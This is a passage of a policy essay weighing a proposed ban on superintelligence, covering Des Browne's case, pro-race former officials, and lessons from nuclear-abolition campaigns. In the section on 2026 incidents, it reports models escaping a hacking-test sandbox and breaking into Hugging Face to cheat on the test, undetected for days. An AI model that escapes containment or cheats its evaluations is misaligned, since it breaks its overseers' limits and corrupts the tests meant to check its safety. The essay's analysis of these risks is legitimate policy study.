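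Physicists could also be wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb yielded fifteen megatons instead of the predicted six or so because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little. A mistake about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

AI scientists have no calculation showing that disaster is likely, so they are not quite reporting the opposite of what the physicists found. Bethe knew which reaction he was worried about and could calculate its limits from measurements, but nobody has an equation for how a superintelligence would behave. The numbers some researchers put on the risk are judgements rather than calculated results.

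The comparison therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably escape control, but it does support waiting. Few people would have wanted the physicists to test the bomb before calculating the risk. Browne could also have made more of the fact that the physicists who checked the danger worked in secret for the project building the bomb. An AI company that certified its own superintelligence as safe would have a similar conflict of interest.

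### Is a method of control really out of sight?

Browne relies mostly on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and on admissions by company executives. In 2023 he was warier of expert forecasts. He reminded Durrant-Whyte that many experts had predicted the first "cybergeddon" when Russia invaded Ukraine, which had not happened.

AI experts disagree as well. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who sits in the Lords, told the January debate that Hinton thinks superintelligence is much closer than many of his colleagues do. Yann LeCun expects it to take a long time and not to come from language models. If LeCun is right, scientists may have decades to find a way to control it.

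In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the extinction threat a story that the AI industry has imposed. Browne instead suspects the companies of playing the threat down. He says their leaders acknowledged the risk many times but now prefer to "cloud the issue" to avoid regulation. Either suspicion might be justified, but a company's motives for discussing a danger don't show whether the danger exists. Ball's charge is also harder to apply to Bengio, who is an academic, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023.

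Browne has a stronger case when he says that people could not control a superintelligence if someone built it tomorrow. Many who hope to solve the problem would agree. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that even Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks getting AI to act on human values is ultimately an engineering problem that people can solve given enough time. The British government has promised up to £15 million for research on the problem. If Soares is right, "no means in sight" describes 2026 and could become false, which is a reason for a conditional ban like the one Browne signed.

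### What the 2026 incidents add

The month after Browne's essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test of their hacking abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests, not a deliberate escape, according to Mondaq (2026).

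The OpenAI incident supports Browne's case more than the Anthropic one does. OpenAI's staff had built an environment to contain the models, but the models found flaws the staff had missed. DT Next reports that the models did this to cheat on the test, that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, and that they went unnoticed for days. A system can therefore pursue an ordinary goal by means its owner has ruled out, and Browne fears the same thing on a much larger scale. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has found that such cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

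But both companies were testing models for their ability to hack, so it is not surprising that the models tried to hack something. People also regained control. OpenAI contained its agents, and both companies could investigate what had happened. The systems were far from superintelligent, and the incidents do not show that a stronger system would permanently resist shutdown. Anthropic's case is mostly evidence of careless preparation, which better procedures could correct.

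The incidents do weaken one reassurance that governments had before July. The House of Lords Library wrote in its briefing for the 8 January debate that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control. This is probably still true of lasting control over a company or a state, but it is no longer true of control over the test environments that developers use to find out whether a model is safe. If developers cannot contain today's models there, it is hard to see how they would safely test a superintelligence.

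### Does any state have an interest in building it?

Browne writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing "a technology that no one can control". This claim is almost true by definition, because the advantages of a superintelligence would depend on someone directing it. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, made a similar argument when he opened the 29 January debate, saying that no nation, including Trump's America and China, would gain from losing control of its military systems.

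Governments that race think they can keep control, or that the chance of losing it is small enough to accept. The example used to explain Beall's position treats losing control as ten times as bad as winning is good, and racing alone is then worthwhile if the risk is below about 9%. If losing control were a thousand times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and it would reach zero only if the loss were infinitely bad. An official confident in American engineers could accept everything Browne writes about uncontrollable technology and still think building superintelligence is in America's interest.

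Rulers also have different interests from their states. A leader who expects to lose a war or an election might take a risk that would be foolish for the country. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, reminded peers of Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Camrose said that some nations have stronger incentives to push ahead quickly than to do so safely.

Browne's conclusion is much easier to defend for countries like Britain. Lord Leong, the minister who answered the 8 January debate, acknowledged that American companies are the main providers of the most advanced models. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm Britain along with everyone else. Even if it stayed under control, the United States or China would probably own it, and British sovereignty would depend on that country's goodwill. Britain therefore has an interest in a ban whether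 or not control is possible. So do most other countries, unless they trust the likely winner or hope to share its gains.

Most of the countries with this interest could not build a superintelligence anyway. The United States and China probably could, and they have the most to gain if it can be controlled. Browne acknowledges that the shared interest he describes holds only "in principle". To get agreement in practice, his coalition would have to persuade both governments that control is very unlikely, or make the consequences of racing worse for them.

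### What a ban on British soil would do

A British ban would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in California or Shenzhen, and Browne acknowledges that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. He sees the ban as a first step that would give Britain the standing to bring other states together. He thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit, in 2023, and founded the first government institute to test advanced models. But that institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and could not protect Britain from a superintelligence built abroad.

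The ban would have some direct effect because Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Hunt. A British law would not meet that condition, and Google could move the work to its American offices. Britain might then lose jobs and influence over the laboratory without slowing the work much.

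Hunt and the Conservative peer Baroness Harding think Britain can set a standard before others do. Their model is Mary Warnock's committee on human fertilisation, which in 1984 proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research. At the time nobody could keep the embryos alive for more than a few days. The rule has lasted about 40 years, and many other countries adopted it. But a country that ignored a ban on superintelligence might hope to gain power over its neighbours, which breaking Warnock's rule would not have given it.

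Hunt also cited arms control, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of states have ratified, and a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Both treaties achieved a lot, but some members cheated on both. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the convention. The world survived those violations, but if Browne is right about superintelligence, a single violation of a ban might be fatal.

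Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister and former chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, accepts the danger. She told the debate that a moratorium was "highly desirable" but not possible in the short term, because Trump's administration would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others. She would start by requiring laboratories to tell the government what they are working on, and companies to report and audit their use of AI. Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable and would consider giving the AI Security Institute the legal power to examine companies' models.

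Ministers are more cautious about regulation than any of them. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. Alex Sobel's private member's bill of September 2026 defines superintelligence partly by its ability to make human authorities ineffective, which is close to Browne's fear. The government has separately rejected emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC that blocking access in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere.

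The objection is correct, but it would apply to nearly every first step towards an international rule. A more serious gap is that Browne's essay doesn't explain how members of the coalition would check on one another, although in 2008 he offered to help nuclear states work out how to verify disarmament. It also doesn't say which states should join first or what members would do about a state that refused. A domestic ban could at least give British officials practice in defining the forbidden research and inspecting data centres for it. That may be the best reason for Britain to begin alone, though Browne doesn't make the argument.

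### Ken McCallum and Richard Hermer

McCallum, the serving head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, has raised the same fear, and he has access to current intelligence that former officials like Browne lack. On 16 October 2025, six days before the 2025 Statement was released, he told a London audience that MI5 needed to scope out future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*).

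Ken McCallum discussed AI's potential for harm in a short passage near the end of a speech about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and called himself, on the whole, a tech optimist. MI5 already uses AI to search images for weapons and messages for signs of a plot. He said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the threat of rogue AI, which makes the effort sound more advanced than the "thinking deeply" he described.

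McCallum did not mention superintelligence, offer evidence that any system had escaped control or ask for a new law. As a serving official, he leaves policy to ministers, so his silence about a ban does not mean he opposes one. Lord Fairfax, who wants a ban, later quoted him in the question for the 8 January debate, and Leong replied for the government that the warning was about responsibility, not panic. McCallum's speech shows that the head of MI5 considers loss of control worth planning for, but not that he thinks it likely.

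Richard Hermer is much more alarmed. He was attorney general for England and Wales, the government's chief legal adviser, for two years. That makes him a borderline case of a former security official, though he says he spent more of that time on national security than on anything else. In an autumn 2026 article, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reproduces, he writes that AI poses an existential risk to humanity and that there is limited time to act. He says the Hugging Face attack helped bring the issue to public attention.

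Hermer shares Browne's fear that people will lose the means to control AI, but admits that nobody knows how large the risk is. He also worries about a danger Browne says little about, which is that AI could give enormous power to the United States, China and a few owners of technology companies even if people keep control of it.

Hermer wants rigorous regulation, international law and a slower pace for the most advanced AI until it is clear that people can manage the risks, but he does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. He points out that nobody would let a manufacturer sell a toaster with a 10% chance of electrocuting its owner. However, a regulator can measure how often toasters fail, and nobody can yet do that for AI.

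Hermer's proposal is broader than Browne's in one respect. Hermer would slow the next generation of models even if none of them came close to superintelligence, whereas Browne would let companies keep improving their models as long as they did not develop superintelligence.

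## Former officers and officials who want to win the race

Robert Dees, a retired US Army major general, also fears that the Pentagon will lose control, in his case over the companies that supply its AI. He and several other former officials want the United States to adopt AI faster or to stay further ahead of China. Most of them do not discuss a ban on superintelligence, so wanting to win the race does not always mean they disagree with Browne or Beall.

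### Dees on speed and dependence

In *A retired general's warning* (Fortune, 15 April 2026), Dees starts from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain military uses of its models, and the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. The relationship collapsed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the armed forces had to find other suppliers. Dees concludes that a few private firms have "effective veto power" over how America uses a decisive military technology.

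Dees thinks this dependence slows the military down. Rivals now improve their systems every few weeks, so an army that has to wait for a supplier's approval gives them an opportunity. China and its partners can adapt an open model such as DeepSeek's without asking anyone. Dees wants Washington to invest in open models that it and its closest allies can inspect, modify and run for themselves. Elected officials and military leaders, not companies, would then decide the limits on autonomy, targeting and surveillance.

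The weak point is openness, because if the US government published a model's weights, China could download them too, and Beall wants to stop that kind of leak. The government could instead own a model and keep it secret, which would give Dees most of what he wants. He compares AI with warships, which he says America builds for itself. Private shipyards build them, but the navy owns the finished ships and can sail them without anyone's permission.

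Dees does not mention superintelligence or take a position on prohibiting it. An officer who dislikes depending on a black box might also dislike a system nobody could control, but Dees does not draw that inference himself.

### Others who want to stay ahead

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser under Joe Biden. His policy was to keep America several generations ahead of China in chips and AI by tightly restricting a small number of critical technologies. In The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he says he took office believing that China was determined to become the world's leading power and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however the competition turned out. He therefore wanted to compete hard while avoiding war and leaving room to cooperate.

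In a 2024 talk, Robert O'Brien, national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, said of China's push in AI and other technologies, "if they win, we lose". His consulting firm, American Global Strategies, quotes the line on its website. In a May 2026 strategy that names no author, the firm argues that America will win by inventing faster and by getting the rest of the world to use American chips and models (American Global Strategies, 2026). The firm wants light regulation, more electricity and a pause of five to ten years on conflicting state AI laws.

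The strategy also says that export controls on general-purpose AI technology may have "outlived their usefulness", because they push China to develop substitutes. Other former officials who want the United States to stay ahead favor such controls. Sullivan built his policy on them, and Saif Khan, who worked on them at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, wants to extend them to the older machines that China still buys to make chips. Khan's think tank projects that stopping those sales now could leave China producing about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

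Ylli Bajraktari comes closest to supporting the race that Browne wants to ban. He was chief of staff to a national security adviser and then ran a government commission on AI, according to Arab News' *Ylli Bajraktari and Dhruva Jaishankar*. He now heads the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* proposed "moonshot" programmes, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI before China. The full memo, SCSP (2025), accepts that American models performed better at the time but warns that China was better organised to pursue AGI. Two months later SCSP's founder, Eric Schmidt, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejected a Manhattan Project.

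### "China won't pause"

Supporters of racing say that American restraint would achieve nothing because China would keep racing. Scott Bessent made the government's case in September 2026: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." There is some evidence for this. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that when American executives proposed pacing that month, China dismissed it as a "Cold War tactic". NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never let any country dominate AI.

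Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) describes a Chinese effort that runs from chips to practical applications. If he is right, American officials may be racing towards something Beijing has not made a priority. But a Chinese company could pursue superintelligence without orders from Beijing, and the government's priorities could change if America seemed about to succeed.

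Gao's remark supports both sides. He promised that China would keep going, but presented this as a way to escape American dominance. Part of China's effort may therefore be a response to American talk of winning, and that part might weaken if both countries held back. Gao does not speak for the government, so this is only a possibility.

The objection that China would carry on alone is strongest against a unilateral halt. Beall does not ask for one, and Browne wants Britain's ban to lead to a global ban. China might stop under a deal even if it would not stop otherwise.

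### A lead as a defence

Bessent also wants to stay ahead because he considers an American lead the best defence. Frudd quotes him as claiming that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". His reasoning is partly sound, because whoever has the best model can find and repair security flaws before an attacker exploits them, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos.

But Bessent was wrong about where attacks come from. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Dodge and Hochberg describe relied on Claude Code, an American company's coding tool. A lead over China does not protect anyone from the leading system. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems is as much a danger at the Pentagon as anywhere else, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

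Rivals can also exploit an American lead. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies said that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. Supporters of the race can rightly answer that this is a reason to guard the models, but the extraction makes the lead less secure than Bessent suggests.

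Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, supports American leadership, but in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* he argues that a lead in computing power provides time, not safety. If a government uses its whole lead to build the next model, it has no extra time to find out whether the current one is controllable.

Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, thinks that even a short delay could leave a country behind permanently. He argues that America could catch up with Soviet missiles by building more of its own, but better AI helps to build still better AI. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) uses this argument to oppose a freeze on development. It is the best reason to fear coming second, but it is also a reason to fear coming first, because a system that improves faster than any rival can follow may also improve faster than its owners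 can test it.

### What a slowdown would cost

In a paper for Forethought, a research non-profit, Parrack (2026) tries to answer the question in its title, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* He takes the safety case for slowing down as given, and suggests that one way to do it is to cap the computing power laboratories use for research while people keep using existing models.

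His main point is that America leads China by a few months in research but by several years in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. Even if China's best model became as good as America's, the United States could therefore run about nine copies for every one that China ran, and do about nine times as much work on cyber defence, weapons design or ordinary business. A slowdown would put the research lead at risk but preserve most of the lead in computing power.

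Bessent himself said on 20 November that China is probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, The Straits Times reported. If he is right, a few months of caution would be less dangerous than his slogan implies.

Parrack's argument is weaker as a defence of the 2025 statement, because a prohibition could last for decades and a ninefold lead might disappear in that time. The lead would also offer little protection if one secret breakthrough mattered more than having nine times the chips, as Brose would expect. But the argument does answer people who claim that any slowdown would let China win.

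### Distrust of verification

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that no treaty would hold. It cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since there were five recognised nuclear states when countries ratified it and four more have since acquired the bomb. In the article's account, most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them, while North Korea and Pakistan went ahead. America cannot offer China such protection in return for giving up superintelligence.

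Some successes came without American protection. Argentina and Brazil were rivals with secret nuclear programmes and no American nuclear guarantee. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and neither built a bomb. Their example is encouraging for inspections between rivals, but Washington and Beijing would find them much harder. Argentina and Brazil had both recently returned to civilian rule, and neither thought the other was about to dominate the world.

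Weak verification also undermines the case for racing. A government that cannot see what Chinese laboratories are doing does not know whether it is ahead, how far ahead, or whether its rival is racing at all. It may take reckless risks to stay ahead of a project that does not exist. Distrust is as good a reason to work on better inspections as it is to refuse a treaty without them. Thousands of employees of AI companies have asked Washington to support an international effort to develop verification tools, according to the same article.

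The administration has agreed to much less. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the US and China would exchange methods of testing models before release in a new dialogue, and that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. An alert channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not detect violations of a ban because it relies on each government to report its own accidents.

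In the payoff example used to explain Beall's position, a state that thinks loss of control is very likely can accept weaker inspections, and so less certainty about compliance, than a state that thinks it is unlikely. Former officials who would never trust a treaty may therefore hold that view as much because they think the risk is low as because they distrust China.

### Certain advantages and a disputed danger

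Armed forces already benefit from AI, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's serving chief digital and AI officer, said in September that a slowdown would be "unilateral disarmament". He said that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with about 80,000 who had used AI at all before it appeared. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that the department uses such tools in intelligence, logistics and contracting. O'Brien's firm says that commanders who can combine data from satellites and other sensors faster than an enemy will have a decisive advantage. A general responsible for soldiers' lives has reason to value these benefits above protection from a danger that experts dispute.

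But the 2025 statement would not affect the Pentagon's platform. America would give up only the advantages of superintelligence itself, which are as speculative as its dangers. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could escape control, on the grounds that nobody has built it, should equally doubt that it would win a war.

This reply depends on how governments would enforce the ban. The draft treaty that caps training would stop companies from building new general-purpose models at today's scale. Armed forces use such models, so the treaty would have a real military downside. Dean Ball's complaint that any workable ban would be much harsher than the statement is strongest here. A former officer could reasonably support the statement and reject the treaty on these grounds.

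Buchanan's concern about adoption makes a slowdown look less harmful. He warns that America could build the best models and still lose a war if the Pentagon failed to use them. He compares this with the tank, which Britain used first, in 1916, but Germany used far better in 1940. If the main obstacle is getting existing models into service, pausing work on more powerful ones would put soldiers at little disadvantage at first. Cyber operations are an exception, because a new model can find flaws in an enemy's software as soon as it is ready.

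### A race without a finishing line

Some critics think both sides have misdescribed the competition. In April 2026 The Cipher Brief, a website for national-security professionals, published *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* by Jon Rosenwasser and Alvin Wang Graylin. Rosenwasser, the only former security official of the two, served as chief financial officer of the American intelligence community and as budget and policy director of the Senate intelligence committee, according to The Cipher Brief's *Dr. Jon Rosenwasser*. Graylin is a technologist with about 35 years in the industry and posts at Stanford and the Asia Society, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

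They argue that AI has no single threshold that would give its owner a decisive or permanent advantage. Unlike the atomic bomb, which a country either has or does not, AI improves continuously and rivals keep copying it. America's lead in the best models had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite export controls. They think the country that spreads AI through its industries first will benefit most economically, and China may be winning that contest. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and developers had made over 180,000 variants.

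They apply the same reasoning to war. Armed forces need models that are tested, certified and suited to the task, and the newest model is often none of these. The US military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, and with a delay that long, it gains little from a three-month lead in models.

Rosenwasser and Graylin would replace the race with help for displaced workers, joint industrial policy with allies, and narrow safety agreements with means of enforcement. They would follow the precedent of Cold War arms control rather than the Manhattan Project. Graylin also accepts that the competition is real, and writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American strategy reflects genuine concerns but rests on an incomplete picture.

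Rosenwasser and Graylin oppose the pursuit of superintelligence mainly as a waste of money and attention, which is far from calling for a ban. They want people to use much more AI, though they worry about cyber weapons, lost jobs and accidental escalation. Browne argues for a ban by treating superintelligence as a new kind of thing, while Rosenwasser and Graylin expect steady improvement, with little room for such a break. Someone persuaded by them might see no need for a ban, because there would be nothing distinct to prohibit.

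Their evidence that rivals caught up with earlier American models, as DeepSeek did with R1, comes from a period when people did most of the research. It does not show that rivals would catch up with a system that was designing its own successor. Brose and Hendrycks expect such a system to create the finishing line that Rosenwasser and Graylin say does not exist. People could lose control of AI even without a finishing line, though, because a model could become too capable to supervise through a series of small improvements. A company might notice these less easily than a sudden leap.

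### Who pays the former officials

AI and defence companies employ many former officials. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board in June 2024. He also joined the company's safety and security committee, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. The article dates from the appointment, so it does not show whether he still holds the seat. Joining the board did not commit him to any view about racing China.

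On 2 November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the army earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that he will advise OpenAI's leaders on using AI for national security. He will also suggest policy changes that could allow more military uses, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. OpenAI has a direct interest in that advice because it agreed earlier in the year to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work, after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed.

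Some people have worked for several of these companies. Joseph Larson oversaw Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software, and worked at Palantir and Anduril before becoming OpenAI's head of government business. ExecutiveBiz's *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board* reports that he has also joined the board of Arkenstone Defense, which helps technology companies sell to the government. Jason Rathje, the founding director of a Pentagon investment office, became the board's executive chairman a week before Larson joined. Rathje is also an executive at webAI, which sells AI that runs on customers' own machines. He has argued in the Washington Examiner that guardrails are not a strategy and that America needs a distributed network of locally controlled AI. He may well be right about soldiers who lose their communications, but he is recommending the kind of product his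 company sells.

O'Brien's interest is less visible. He advises corporations on government policy and sits on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, according to American Global Strategies' *Robert C. O'Brien*. His firm's strategy opposes broad export controls but does not name the firm's clients, so readers cannot tell whether any of them would profit from selling more chips to China.

Companies also promote the idea of the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that America must win "the AI War". It quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist, on Washington's open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer has an interest of its own, because the Future of Life Institute helps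 fund its publisher.

Former officials on that side have ties too. Beall is paid to lobby for limits on AI. Jon Wolfsthal, who signed the 2025 statement, has been director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists. The Future of Life Institute, which worked on the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published his endorsement while the two organizations were partners. Wolfsthal had spent years on arms control before the partnership, and nothing suggests that it changed his mind.

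The Pentagon can probably offer far more money than campaign groups can, since its budget request for AI alone was $1.8 billion in 2024. But people often take jobs with organisations they already agree with, so a salary is weak evidence that someone's opinion is insincere. It helps to check whether the opinion came before the job. Sullivan, who now teaches at Harvard, was already trying to keep America ahead when he ran the policy in the White House.

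## What happened when retired officials opposed nuclear weapons and backed the Iran deal

Former security officials had campaigned together on nuclear issues long before the 2025 statement. Retired officers called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in 1996, four American statesmen did the same in 2007, and retired officers took opposite sides over a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015. Only the 2007 campaign plausibly had much influence on policy, and it had the help of a new president who already agreed with the four statesmen.

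### The generals' statements of December 1996

On 4 December 1996 two retired American generals, Lee Butler and Andrew Goodpaster, released a joint statement in Washington that made the complete elimination of nuclear weapons the "ultimate objective". The next day 61 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries published a longer statement in London. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pro-Nuclear-Weapon-Abolition statements by Retired Generals & Admirals* (1996) lists 19 Americans, 18 Russians, two Indians and a Pakistani among the signatories, and nobody from China or Israel.

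Goodpaster had been NATO's supreme commander in Europe from 1969 to 1974, with about 7,000 nuclear weapons under his command. Butler had run US Strategic Command, which is responsible for America's long-range nuclear weapons, until 1994, and had spent years studying the plan for using them. According to the Center for Public Integrity, someone playing the president in drills would ask him over the phone what to do. Butler later wrote that he lost "innumerable friends" by speaking out.

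Both statements proposed that the United States disarm gradually and alongside other nuclear powers. Butler and Goodpaster wanted the nuclear powers to take their weapons off alert, store the warheads separately and reduce their arsenals step by step. The larger group proposed that the United States and Russia cut to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each, and that the other nuclear states then join in. It wanted worldwide inspections and an agreed way to stop secret programmes by force. It set no deadline for abolition because it thought the nuclear powers would refuse one.

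Although Goodpaster had signed a call for abolition, he was even more cautious when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in February 1997. He said that America must keep a reliable arsenal as long as other countries had nuclear weapons, and that it could decide later about the last ones. In the meantime, he thought each nuclear power might reduce its arsenal to 100 or 200 weapons.

### The replies from the government and Richard Perle

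The White House rejected the call to abolish nuclear weapons almost immediately. A spokesman said on 5 December that deterrence would remain "the cornerstone of our strategy" for at least some time, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996).

Walter Slocombe, the under secretary of defense for policy, gave a fuller answer at the February hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997). He praised the two generals and accepted abolition as a distant goal, but he thought America still needed nuclear weapons to deter Russia and hostile smaller states, and to reassure allies who might otherwise build their own. He also expected crises to be dangerous in a world without nuclear weapons, because each government would wonder whether to start a secret programme before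 its rival did. A ban on superintelligence could similarly tempt governments to develop it in secret before their rivals did.

Richard Perle, a senior defence official under Ronald Reagan, was much harsher. He argued that inspectors could never find every hidden warhead and that every state able to cheat would do so, except perhaps the United States. A handful of bombs would then make their owner a great power. He also accused some Russian signatories of hypocrisy. One of them, Lev Rokhlin, chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, which had still not ratified START II, a treaty limiting each side to 3,000–3,500 strategic warheads.

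Perle also objected to the way the officers used their rank. He said their statements contained political judgements about treaties, terrorists and rival governments, and that officials should not give these extra weight because generals had made them. This was a fair criticism of much of the text, but less fair to Butler, who knew from his own work how the war plan operated and how it might fail. Perle called the strategy that Butler had overseen "ludicrous". Perle also made political judgements of his own when he confidently predicted how other states would behave.

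### What the 1996 statements achieved

In *A Post-Cold War Nuclear Strategy Model*, a study for a US Air Force institute, Hall, Capello and Lambert (1998) found that the debate soon died out among the people who made nuclear policy. Butler was more positive, saying he had achieved "a legitimate public debate". The Senate hearing partly supports his claim, but it did not lead the government to adopt his programme.

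Butler's one apparent success came in March 1997, when Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki to seek a limit of 2,000–2,500 strategic warheads each. Arms Control Today reports that Butler counted this as progress. But Slocombe had told the Senate a month earlier that the administration was ready to negotiate further cuts once START II took effect, so the administration probably did not need persuading. START II never took effect, and the two governments never concluded the treaty they had planned at Helsinki. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty the following year.

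The officers may have had a less direct influence. Hall and her co-authors suggested that cutting to 1,000 warheads might look moderate beside cutting to zero. A newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists argued that the officers were making the goal of abolition respectable. More than 100 public figures, including Jimmy Carter and Mikhail Gorbachev, endorsed that goal in a declaration that Butler announced in February 1998, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Abolition* (1998). But Gorbachev had wanted abolition since the 1980s, so his signature is not evidence that the officers changed his mind.

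The 2025 statement could have a similar effect by making slower AI development look like a compromise. So far this is only a possibility. Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, but he was also worried about recent accidents and his own company's research.

### Four statesmen and a president who agreed with them

On 4 January 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Shultz and Kissinger had been secretaries of state under Republican presidents, and Perry had been Clinton's defense secretary. Nunn, a Democrat, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where Des Browne later became vice-chair. In *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, David Krieger, a veteran disarmament campaigner, wrote that the people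 making the proposal amazed him more than the proposal itself (Krieger, 2007).

Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007) opposed nuclear weapons without disowning their careers. They wrote in *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear deterrence had been essential in the Cold War but was becoming less effective and more hazardous. More countries were acquiring the bomb without the safeguards that Washington and Moscow had developed over decades, and a terrorist group might not fear retaliation.

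They called for the abolition of nuclear weapons and proposed eight steps towards that goal. Governments would cut their arsenals, give leaders more warning time before a launch, remove short-range weapons and ratify the test ban. They would also secure nuclear material, control uranium enrichment, stop producing material for bombs and try to settle the regional conflicts that lead countries to want nuclear weapons. They thought other countries would not see the steps as fair without the goal, or the goal as realistic without the steps. Seventeen other people endorsed the article, including William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

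Both major candidates in the 2008 presidential campaign took up the idea. John McCain, the Republican, said that he shared Reagan's dream of a world without nuclear weapons. Barack Obama called in Berlin for work towards such a world to begin, and after his election he supported the four authors' initiative by name, according to *A Joint Enterprise* (Andreasen, 2009). Steve Andreasen had himself endorsed the 2007 article, but Obama's words and later actions support his account.

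In Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He added that this might not happen in his lifetime and that the country would keep an arsenal as long as others did. His programme included five of the article's eight steps: deeper cuts, the test ban, an end to production of bomb material, better security for existing stocks, and an international supply of reactor fuel. The four authors met him in the Oval Office the following month. Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2024), a collection of their articles, includes a photograph of the meeting.

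Obama already supported nuclear disarmament before the article appeared. He had written about the nuclear freeze movement as a student in 1983, and as a senator he had worked on securing old Soviet weapons. The article made his position less politically risky, because an opponent who called it naive would also have to explain why Kissinger and Shultz shared it.

### From Prague to New START

A year after the Prague speech, Obama signed New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The article deserves little credit for the negotiations, because almost any president would have had a reason to seek a new treaty. The previous one had expired in December 2009, and without a replacement the two countries would have had no right to inspect each other's forces.

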